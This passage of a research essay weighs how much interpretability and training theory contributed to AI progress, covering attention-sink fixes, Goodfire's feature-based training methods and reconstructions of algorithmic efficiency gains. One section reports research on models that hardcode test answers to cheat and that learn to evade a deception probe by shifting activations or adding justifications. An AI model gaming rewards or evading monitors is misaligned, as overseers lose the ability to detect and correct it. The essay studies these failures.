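Attention sinks and registers are probably best described as successes for looking inside trained networks, but not for circuit analysis. The work on register neurons comes closest to circuit analysis. Fixing checkerboard patterns was debugging, since the fault was in the architecture from the start.

### How the repairs fare on the four tests

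StreamingLLM, the learned offset and registers each followed a diagnosis of the fault, but gated attention mostly did not. Qiu and colleagues found the best gate by comparing variants and only then examined what it did to the sinks. They cite a 2023 paper by Bondarenko and colleagues that had used gates to help heads do nothing, so an understanding of the problem may have helped draw attention to the idea.

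Most of these repairs would probably have come soon anyway. Researchers had noticed in 2019 that heads in BERT put surplus attention on punctuation and separators. By 2023 Miller, Bondarenko's group, Xiao's group and Darcet's group were all working on versions of the same problem, for different reasons. Registers resemble the memory tokens another group added to translation models in 2020. A developer could have found StreamingLLM's fix from the loss alone, by noticing that the collapse begins when the first token leaves the window and then trying to keep that token. Looking at the attention showed why this works and made it easier to see that a single learned number could do the same job.

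The repairs do best on scale, since learned offsets are now used in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. If work on attention sinks counts as interpretability, the offsets are the clearest counterexample to Chan's remark about scaling. But nobody has measured their compute-equivalent gain, and their main benefit is more efficient attention on long texts.

These repairs relied on knowledge of what parts of a trained network do, for example that a background patch stores information about the whole image, or that a head attends to the first token as a way of doing nothing. Loss curves and weight statistics would not have revealed these facts. They are unusually easy to find and use because the same oddity appears in many models, stands out in a simple plot, and can be fixed in the part of the system that people design by hand.

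## Using internal features to steer training

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, wants to go beyond repairing the architecture and use a network's internal features to change what training produces. Its researchers have used features to reward a model for correcting its own mistakes and to predict what a dataset will teach. Both methods can give developers better control over a model's behavior, but there is little evidence yet that they do so with fewer resources than methods that don't use the model's internals.

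### Choosing what a model learns from an example

In February 2026, Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, set out a plan he called intentional design. According to Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a model in ordinary training learns either everything an example teaches or nothing. McGrath proposes splitting the change an example would make to a model into parts, labeling each part in words, and letting the developer choose which parts to keep.

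The essay's example is a text that does basic arithmetic in pirate speech. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic, but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature $f$ has a direction $v_f$ and a label that software generates automatically. For a text of $T$ tokens, its score is

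$$\text{score}_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{f,t}\,(g_t\cdot v_f)$$

where $a_{f,t}$ is how active the feature is at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations there. A score far from zero means that training on the text would push strongly on that feature.

This breakdown includes the pirate features, but also features for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic or pirates. If a user complains about the pirate talk, the developer can find the labels that match the complaint and leave the corresponding parts out of the update.

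McGrath admits that this way of reading gradients is somewhat hacky and that ordinary methods could solve the pirate problem. A developer could generate arithmetic solutions without pirate speech, or train on pairs of solutions with and without it. The claimed advantage of intentional design is that it works on each example during training and needs no extra data. McGrath hopes that a language model given written principles will eventually make the choice for every example.

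### Removing a direction and adding one

The obvious way to leave out pirate speech is to project its direction $v$ (scaled to length one) out of the gradient:

$$g' = g - (g\cdot v)\,v$$

McGrath says this fails because the model learns another way to express the same thing. As a toy example, let $p = a + b$ measure how much a model talks like a pirate, where $a$ works through the labeled direction and $b$ through everything else. Both start at 0, and the loss on pirate text is $(1-p)^2$. Projecting out the direction keeps $a$ at 0, but the loss still falls as $b$ rises, so training raises $b$ to 1 and the model talks as much like a pirate as it would have without the projection.

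Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this on a real model with a nastier trait. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" answers, such as advice on how to manipulate people, then had another model score its answers for evil from 0 to 100. The direction they used was a persona vector, the average activation over evil responses minus the average over non-evil ones.

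| Gradient along the evil direction | Score after evil data | Score after normal data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| Forced to weaken the trait | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Forced to strengthen the trait | 96.1 | 97.7 |

Removing the gradient along the direction had almost no effect, but forcing its sign had a very large effect. Forcing the sign is not practical, because the model became incoherent when the researchers did this for more than one pass through the data.

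Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, works better. The developer adds the persona vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. In the toy model, this makes $p = a + b + s$. With $s = 1$, the loss is zero from the start, so $a$ and $b$ stay at 0, and $p$ returns to 0 when the developer removes $s$. With $s = 2$, $p$ overshoots its target, and training pushes $a + b$ down to $-1$. Grant and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen, where adding a little of the evil vector lowered the loss on evil text, while adding more raised it and reversed the gradient along the evil direction.

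On the most extreme data, steering cut the evil score from 91.7 to 33.3. Inoculation prompting, a much simpler method, did equally well, cutting the score to 31.6. It adds a request to be evil during training and drops it afterwards, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. On Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation prompting cut the score to 0.9, while steering cut it only to 55.8.

Steering was far better than prompting at removing a trait the model already had, as expected from the toy model. Compared with further training on evil data without any defense, steering lowered the score by 61 points, while the varied prompts lowered it by less than 1. A single fixed prompt did better than the varied ones, but still much worse than steering. Results also depend heavily on the trait. On a smaller Qwen model, steering cut the score for pirate speech from 95.2 to 2.5 but barely changed the score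 for making things up, from 99.2 to 98.5.

Both methods also kept the model from fully learning a harmless trait. When the researchers rewrote the evil data in capital letters, a model trained with neither method wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% with steering and 54.8% with inoculation prompts. Stronger settings stopped nearly all the evil behavior but also blocked the capitals.

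### Rewarding a model with its own features

Goodfire's most complete demonstration, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026), addresses hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as facts. It applied reinforcement learning to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Scoring answers for factual accuracy usually takes a person or a strong model with web search, which is too expensive for millions of attempts. Earlier research had found that a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when its answers do not reflect this. *Features as Rewards* therefore trained probes on the activations to do the scoring.

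Gemma first answered about 21,000 factual questions several times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 5 million claims from the answers, checked them on the web, and found 23% unsupported. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. Four probes were trained on Gemini's labels. One locates claims, one estimates the probability that a claim is unsupported, and the other two grade corrections and retractions.

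When the second probe gives a claim a probability of at least 0.7, Gemma has to keep the claim, correct it or retract it. During training, Gemma made 32 attempts at each flagged claim. The probes supplied the reward if a separate check by the original Gemma rated the attempt readable and specific. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed each attempt, so the model in training could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote.

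Gemma first learned an easy way to earn reward, which was to retract falsehoods rather than correct them. After 60 steps, it retracted about half of the falsehoods that the probes caught and corrected under 3%. The researchers had set up an adjustable penalty to hold retractions to 40% of repairs. By step 360, Gemma retracted 36% and corrected 17%, so the total share repaired was about the same as at step 60, but many more of the repairs supplied the right fact.

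### What the 58% reduction includes

The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucination, applies to Gemma running together with the probes. The probes flag doubtful claims as Gemma writes, and the system inserts a repair after each one before Gemma continues. The system can also generate 32 repairs and use the probes to select the best. The values in the table come from applying the paper's formula to its published counts, averaged over three runs.

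| Setup | Unsupported claims per response | After repairs and false alarms | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | 17.5 | |
| Trained Gemma alone | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original Gemma, repairs inserted | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained Gemma, repairs inserted | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained Gemma, best of 32 repairs inserted | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

Choosing the best of 32 repairs adds only about one percentage point. The probes and inserted repairs contribute far more, cutting errors by 31% even in the original Gemma, and training adds another 26 points. Without the probes, the trained model makes only 10% fewer errors.

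Inserted repairs help partly because Gemma makes fewer unsupported claims after them. Prasad and colleagues attribute 35 of the 58 points to this effect. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, notes that the original model gains 24.9 points from the same effect without any training. One explanation is that correcting an error early in a response keeps later claims from building on it. The repairs may also make the model more cautious in general.

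The system has side effects. About 15% of the claims the probes flag are not false. The original Gemma kept 38% of these, but the trained model changed nearly all of them, presumably because keeping a claim earned no reward. This does little harm at one false alarm per response, but would do much more with a less accurate probe. Responses also occasionally degenerated after many repairs.

Prasad and colleagues found little other damage. The trained model on its own made about as many claims as the original (63.4 per response against 63.6), so it did not reduce errors by claiming less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks were mostly within a point of the original's, though its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. However, these benchmark tests may have been too crude to detect much. The original Gemma scored only 23.3 on MATH in this setup, compared with 83.8 in Google's report.

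### The cost of the probes and the missing baseline

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to provide the rewards would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 steps, or 3.5 cents for each of 9.8 million attempts. The probes cost $3,818, about 90 times less, but this leaves out the labels needed to train them. Gemini graded about 660,000 repairs for the two reward probes, which would cost about $23,000 at the same price. Including those grades reduces the saving to a factor of about 13, before counting the web checks on 5 million claims. The saving grows if developers use the same probes for more training.

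The usual alternative to an expensive judge is a reward model, a language model trained to predict the judge's grades. The probes do the same job with the same kind of labels. The main difference is that they read the activations of a model whose weights stay fixed, while training a reward model usually changes its weights. Prasad and colleagues argue that simple probes should need fewer labels and leave less room for the model to exploit mistakes in the reward. This is plausible, but the paper's main experiments do not compare the probes with a reward model trained on the same grades, or with the simpler option of fine-tuning Gemma on the repairs that Gemini approved.

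The paper compares the probes with Gemma grading its own repairs in words. When each was used to select from 256 repairs, the probes' selections were correct nearly 15 percentage points more often. But the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma as a judge was not trained on any, so some of the advantage may come from those grades rather than from reading the activations.

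### Can a model learn to evade the probe?

Training against a probe could teach a model to evade it instead of behaving better. Evasion would also make the probe useless for monitoring the model later. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, using a coding task where models cheat by writing the expected test answers directly into their programs. They penalized models that set off a deception probe, and found two kinds of evasion. In one, the model's activations changed so that its deceptive text no longer set off the probe. In the other, the text itself changed, typically to include a justification for the cheating that did not set off the probe.

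Activations drifted during reinforcement learning even without the penalty, and the penalty encouraged only the second kind of evasion. Some models became honest when the penalty was large enough and the limit on how far the model could move from its starting point was strong enough.

Goodfire's frozen copy rules out the first kind of evasion during training, because nothing the model does to its own activations can affect the reward. The second kind is still possible, since Gemma could learn to write false corrections that the probes score as correct when they read the frozen copy's activations. Prasad and colleagues reply that good repairs were easier to learn than evasion in this case. Their evidence is that Gemini's checks confirmed that the repairs got better, and that the probes chose repairs equally well from the trained model's activations without being retrained.

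This is good evidence for a run of 360 steps, but it is weaker than a fully independent test because Gemini supplied the probes' labels and judged the results with the same prompts. The probes could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, and the evaluation would have missed them. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk, and they acknowledge that more training might eventually produce evasion. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also notes that there is limited general understanding of how to use monitors in training.

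McGrath discusses the related objection that developers who use interpretability in training can no longer rely on it as an independent test of the trained model. McGrath's answer is to train with tools that need little compute and test with different, more thorough ones. But McGrath concedes that the most successful current tools share an assumption about how models represent things, which could make them miss the same problems.

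### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Features can also be useful before training starts. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) studied Dolci, an open dataset of preference pairs. Each pair contains a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. A model can therefore learn any trait that tends to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, including emojis or flattery.

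Bhalla and colleagues ran the pairs through Llama-3.1-8B and used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that were more active in the preferred responses. They predicted that these features would become more common after training. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what changed for features compared across the whole dataset, and 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompts.

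The search found preferences in the data that surely no one intended to teach. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a group of pairs in which the preferred response is a story about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the rejected response declines to write it. A more serious problem was that many pairs favored complying with harmful requests presented as fiction. Models trained on the data refused harmful requests less often than before. Ai2, the institute behind the Olmo models, describes the research as a test of whether the method could trace a known regression to its source and reveal changes no one had thought to look for.

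Finding such problems was easier than fixing them. The most reliable fix, reward shaping, changes the reward $r$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly the response expresses the unwanted feature, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Reversing the sign encourages a feature instead. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the method fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the improvement in general ability. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit in these tests.

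Narrower problems were harder to fix. The researchers tried to reduce four behaviors that appeared only with certain prompts, including flattery in response to nonsensical physics. Only one, inventing web links on sensitive topics, fell by a statistically significant amount. Features also overlapped. Training a model to use less bold text usually reduced its emojis and tables as well. Sparse-autoencoder features were more selective than ordinary probes but removed less of the unwanted formatting.

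It is unclear how much of this a developer could do with ordinary data curation. A text search can count emojis in preferred and rejected responses, and a language model could read samples and list the differences. Goodfire argues that a language model would have to guess what training will pick up, whereas its own method measures this directly. That is reasonable, but a test comparing the two would be more convincing. *Predictive Data Debugging* shows that Goodfire's method can find problems few people would think to search for, such as the fish stories. *From Data to Behavior* proposes another way to predict unintended behavior from a model's internals, which is to average the model's internal representations of a dataset, add the average to its activations, and see how its behavior changes.

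### Control without circuits

None of these methods uses a circuit. A probe can estimate whether a claim is true without anyone knowing how the network computes this, and a persona vector is the difference between two average activations. The labels on sparse-autoencoder features do not explain what computes the features or how the network then uses them. McGrath says designing circuits will require understanding them first, which researchers are only beginning to do.

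The methods still depend on knowledge of trained networks rather than theory of training, since loss curves and weight statistics would not show which direction corresponds to evil. *Features as Rewards* needed the least knowledge of this kind. It relied only on knowing that the activations contain usable information about truth, which probes could be trained to extract.

The gain is mainly better control of behavior. In each response, the full system replaces about one falsehood with a correct statement and withdraws about two others. This helps people who rely on the answers, but the trained model is no better at mathematics or reasoning, and a compute-equivalent gain would not measure this benefit. Pushing a trait too hard can reduce capability. When Bhalla and colleagues used reward shaping to make a model more playful, its general test scores fell steadily as playfulness increased.

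Researchers had found information about truth in activations before Goodfire used it as a reward, so the knowledge came first. It is much less certain that the gains depended on this knowledge, because inoculation prompting often matches preventative steering, and a conventional reward model might match the probes. The evidence on scale is also limited, since the hallucination experiment used a 12-billion-parameter model and the largest test of reward shaping used a 70-billion-parameter one.

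Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the results, since it offers a platform called Silico for this kind of model design and advertises it in its posts about the hallucination and data studies. Goodfire researchers also co-wrote the preventative steering study. All three papers report failures and side effects in detail, which makes them more credible, but if outside groups compared these methods with well-tuned conventional ones, the results would be stronger evidence.

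## How much of AI's progress each kind of understanding explains, and why

The gains measured so far from either kind of understanding are mostly small. A better split between model size and data gave a gain of about 2 times over Gopher, and Muon with Hyperball gives 1.2 to 1.3 times over a well-tuned AdamW. Among designs inspired by a circuit, Hyena has the best figure, about 1.2 times. Over the same period, all algorithmic improvements together made training thousands of times more efficient by some estimates, and most of that progress came from neither kind of understanding.

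### What made up a 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving about every eight months. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models, so they could estimate the total reduction but not which inventions produced it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify those inventions by running experiments.

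Researchers started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Older alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
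| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

Even these figures are probably too high. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted the normalization, position encoding, activation function and schedule together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than it did in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

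At this scale, all the changes since the LSTM together gave a factor of 7.9. Published estimates give further factors of perhaps 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only a few of many small networks), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplied together, these come to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

The missing factor seems to come mainly from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted the loss as a function of compute $C$:

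$$L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}, \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

To match a transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM needs compute proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.39}$. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's required compute to the transformer's by $10^{0.39}$, or about 2.4. A transformer without the later components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so those components reduce the compute needed by a roughly constant factor at any scale.

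Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and got a 3,360-fold total gain. Because the gains multiply, comparing their shares of the total requires logarithms.

| Change | Factor | $\log_{10}$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
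| Mixture-of-experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues excluded data and tokenizers because the estimates for them were too uncertain. Data and tokenizers could contribute a factor of about 5 if their gains multiplied in full, but the ablations suggest they would not.

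The Chinchilla correction is the only item in the table that clearly came from theory of training, and no item came from knowledge of a circuit. The table omits muP because the comparison assumes that developers tuned every model well, and it omits Muon because Muon appeared after 2023.

Even the 16% is probably too high, because it assumes that developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' law exactly. Under that law, the best use of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations is to train a model with about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. But OpenAI used a somewhat larger budget to train the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or 23 per parameter. That is already close to the Chinchilla ratio, and only the largest models of the time were far from it.

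The transformer, by far the largest item, owed little to either kind of understanding. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for translation. Translation networks already combined attention with recurrence, and the researchers dropped the recurrence so that chips could process all of a text's tokens at once during training. They chose among versions by training them and comparing the results. They had no theory predicting that a transformer's loss would fall faster with compute than an LSTM's, and they were not copying a circuit from a trained network.

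### How far to trust the reconstruction

The LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic. A small error in an exponent can change the estimate a lot over that range. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, the transformer's advantage would grow 29-fold over five orders of magnitude instead of 87-fold.

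Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. When they held the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. In every case, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together made up most of the progress, so the ranking is much more reliable than the total.

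Poor tuning could also distort the comparison, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The gain from mixture-of-experts may also be underestimated. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies, with estimated gains of 7 for a budget of $10^{22}$ operations and 20 for $10^{20}$. Using 7 instead of 2 would lower the transformer's share to about 63% and the Chinchilla correction's to 14%.

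By this reconstruction, much of the total gain may come from one invention that becomes more valuable as compute budgets grow, rather than from a steady stream of inventions. If developers trained ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the algorithm, their methods would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. At a fixed budget of $10^{16}$ operations, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at a factor of perhaps 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to Moore's law over ten years.

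This gives scaling laws some indirect credit that the table leaves out. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, then whatever persuaded developers to pay for larger runs also increased the gain from using the transformer. Forecasts that a larger model would reliably have a lower loss surely helped persuade them, but nobody has measured how much.

### Better data

Another large part of the progress came from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared progress in data with progress in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from Ai2. The earliest text collection contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was filtered by a classifier trained to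 pick out text that improves models. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text collection, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests because losses on different texts are not comparable.

At $10^{19}$ operations, six years of better data were worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and six years of better recipes a 3.7-fold increase. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a model effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains in compute overlapped considerably. Patel and Han put the combined gain at a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas fully independent gains would multiply to 44.

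Large models may benefit less from this kind of data work, because aggressive filtering leaves less text and a large model would have to train on it many times. Patel and Han also think that compute efficiency understates the value of model research, because much of that research kept large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such improvements, which include some of muP's benefits, hardly show up in small experiments.

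Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued on broader grounds that data is important. Epoch AI thinks Millidge's strongest point is about synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

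An informal calculation gives a similar result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) starts from nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for \$73 of computing. Training GPT-2 cost about \$43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. By the post's guess, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, running the computation more efficiently for 2.5 and better data for 8.

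Most improvements in training data seem to have come from trial and error. Researchers try a new filter or a new mix of sources, train a small model on the result and check whether its scores improve. Theory of training or interpretability may also have contributed.

### Trial and error in public

The NanoGPT speedrun, where Muon first appeared, is a rare case in which at least the successful part of the trial and error is all public. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

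| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or library | 6.7 |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 |

METR also judged how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate changes together gave a factor of about 21. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool for computing attention. Muon was among the deeper ideas and is the clearest example with roots in theory. None of the examples METR gives came from studying a trained circuit.

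Contestants set most of the early records by applying published research. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. This suggests that contestants borrowed less once they had used the published ideas that were easy to adopt, although METR's labels involve judgment and the list of records omits failed attempts.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that almost all of the speedrun's gains came from needing fewer arithmetic operations, rather than from running the same operations faster. They are therefore mostly compute-equivalent gains in the usual sense, but on a model with about 124 million parameters.

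### Automated trial and error

AI agents can now do much of this searching. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asked agents only to reproduce 19 known speedrun records, with optional hints that could be as detailed as a paper's description of the change. By March 2026, the official record history credited four new records jointly to a person and an AI agent. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but found them similar to recent human contributions. An agent called Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a problem people had missed for months.

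Agents can also run many more experiments than a person would have the patience for. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent for two days to improve the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Fortune reports an 11% speedup in training when these were applied together to a somewhat larger model.

Such searches can also cover architectures. *AlphaLab* (2026) let agents change a model's depth, width, attention, normalization and optimizer, as long as the model had fewer than 100 million parameters and trained within 20 minutes. The results depended heavily on which AI model did the searching. The best design found by Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.758 bits per byte of text (lower is better), and GPT-5.2's best reached 0.970. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.869 with a different recipe that combined Muon and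 AdamW.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows more clearly what these searches depend on. Two agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, spent two weeks on the version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. They did about 10,000 training runs. The better agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

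The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but neither improved on the baseline when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new. Their best recipes combined published methods, including variants of Muon and SOAP, and they also credited Hyperball in their thank-you notes to other contestants. Some of their choices were mistakes according to theory of training, such as rejecting a new optimizer without first retuning its learning rate. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

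In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), humans made no choices once a search had started. The agents improved recipes for three tasks, including training small language models, again by combining and transferring known techniques.

Newer models have since searched much more effectively. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after nearly nine days and 811 experiments. The human record was by then 2,600, so the agent closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the record. It had closed only 41% after one day, so longer searches helped.

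Automated search is reducing the value of theory that only saves small experiments. A person might have needed years to find the right constants for a new optimizer, but an agent might find them in a week. No one can afford 10,000 runs of a frontier model, though, so an agent still needs a way to apply what it finds on small models to large ones, and muP and scaling laws help with this.

Searching with small models also risks discarding the best ideas. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the Chinchilla correction is worth a factor of only about 1.2 at $10^{20}$ operations, compared with 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$. A search on small models might reject a change that helps less than this at small scale, or even slightly hurts. Knowing how a method's loss scales could therefore become more valuable as experiments get cheaper.

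### Training already improves the circuits

One likely reason theory of training has contributed more to AI's progress than knowledge of circuits is that training works on the circuits directly. Gradient descent adjusts every weight to lower the loss, so it has already built and refined whatever circuits it can. GPT-2 small's name-mover heads, for example, already do their job, and learning how they operate does not make them do it better.

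People choose the batch size, network width and number of tokens, which ordinary training does not adjust. A bad choice can persist for years, as it did with the first scaling law, so understanding training better can help by correcting such mistakes.

Theorists of training also tend to measure the quantity that developers want to improve. A scaling law relates loss to compute, so its practical value is obvious. By contrast, a circuit for completing sentences about John and Mary affects such a tiny part of all text that even repairing it perfectly would hardly change the average loss.

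If this explanation is right, looking inside a trained network should help most with faults that training alone cannot fix. The cases support this. Training could not change the fact that a head's attention weights add up to one, so the designers of the learned offset had a fault to fix. Early state-space models could not reliably recall earlier tokens, however long they were trained.

### Findings that correspond to a setting

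A finding is also much easier to use if it specifies how to change something developers control. muP gives a learning rate for each type of layer, and the Chinchilla law gives a model size and an amount of data. No setting adds a circuit for arithmetic or removes one for flattery. Developers can influence circuits only through the data, the architecture or the reward, and they rarely know in advance which circuits will result.

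The exceptions on both sides support this explanation. The edge of stability belongs to theory of training but does not imply a particular change, which may be why it has led to no clear gain. Researchers found attention sinks inside trained models, but fixing them takes just one extra number per head, and the fix appeared in large open models within about two years. A finding's usefulness may therefore depend more on whether it corresponds to a setting than on whether it concerns training or a trained network.

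### A young field with other aims

Interpretability may not be good enough yet to improve capabilities much. Hobbhahn and Chan expected it to become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for safety. Some interpretability researchers go further and claim that understanding a network helps people align it about as much as it helps them make it more capable. Suppose a tool explained how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, chooses its moves so completely that a programmer could write the same algorithm by hand. Anyone with that tool could probably improve many other systems too. Current tools fall far short of this, so on this view they pose little danger but also help little with alignment.

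The record on safety fits the argument fairly well. Potts, who defends interpretability against its critics, concedes that it has not come close to making AI safer for people. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behavior and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit that caused the problem.

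But this is a guess about a tool that does not exist, and strict proportionality looks doubtful. muP made training more efficient but did not help anyone understand a model's goals or beliefs, and Goodfire's probes reduced Gemma's false statements without improving its mathematics. So a piece of knowledge can help much more with one aim than with the other. The argument is most plausible for very deep understanding, as in the AlphaGo example, where the same explanation would serve almost any purpose.

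Even if interpretability were just as useful for capabilities per hour of work, it would have produced fewer gains so far, because far fewer people work on it than on making models more capable. Many interpretability researchers also chose the field because of safety. Lowering the loss of a well-tuned model is difficult even for people who try to do it every day, so researchers with other goals would seldom do it by accident.

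### Hand-built structure and scale

The bitter lesson is a different explanation. If it holds, copying a mechanism from one network is a poor use of effort, because a larger network would learn the same mechanism or a better one. Theory of training mostly avoids this problem, since muP and scaling laws don't depend on assumptions about what a model should learn and are most useful when developers scale up.

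Potts replies that interpretability need not lead to highly customized designs, and cites position encodings as an example. Researchers studied how transformers represent position, found the limits of assigning each position a fixed code, and developed schemes that helped make very long contexts possible. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the rotary scheme gave a gain of 1.44 over the original sinusoidal one. The experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens, so they probably miss most of the rotary scheme's benefit for long texts.

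The reply works for general changes of this kind, which also include the learned offset and gated attention, but it relies on Potts's broad definition of interpretability. The bitter lesson still seems to hold for designs modeled on a specific circuit, such as H3. It therefore explains why some of the gains did not last, but not why there were so few to begin with.

### Gains that nobody recorded

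Some of the apparent difference could come from how people assign credit. A paper on scaling laws gets credit whenever someone trains a large model, but an engineer who fixes a bug after glancing at a plot of attention weights may never mention the plot. Potts argues that sustained informal study of attention and outlier activations led to many fundamental improvements, which people rarely count as successes for interpretability.

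The leading labs also keep many of their methods secret. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds ways to save compute. He put most of these savings at a factor of about 1.2, some at about 2 and a few at about 10, and guessed that together they came to a factor of about 4 a year.

According to the post, algorithms alone probably could not improve this fast for long, and some of the measured progress may be counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because data now moves less efficiently between chips. If engineers bring usage back to 60%, they have in one sense made training 1.5 times as efficient. But an outsider would see only more chips used as efficiently as before, so counting both the new chips and the 1.5-fold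 gain would count the same growth twice.

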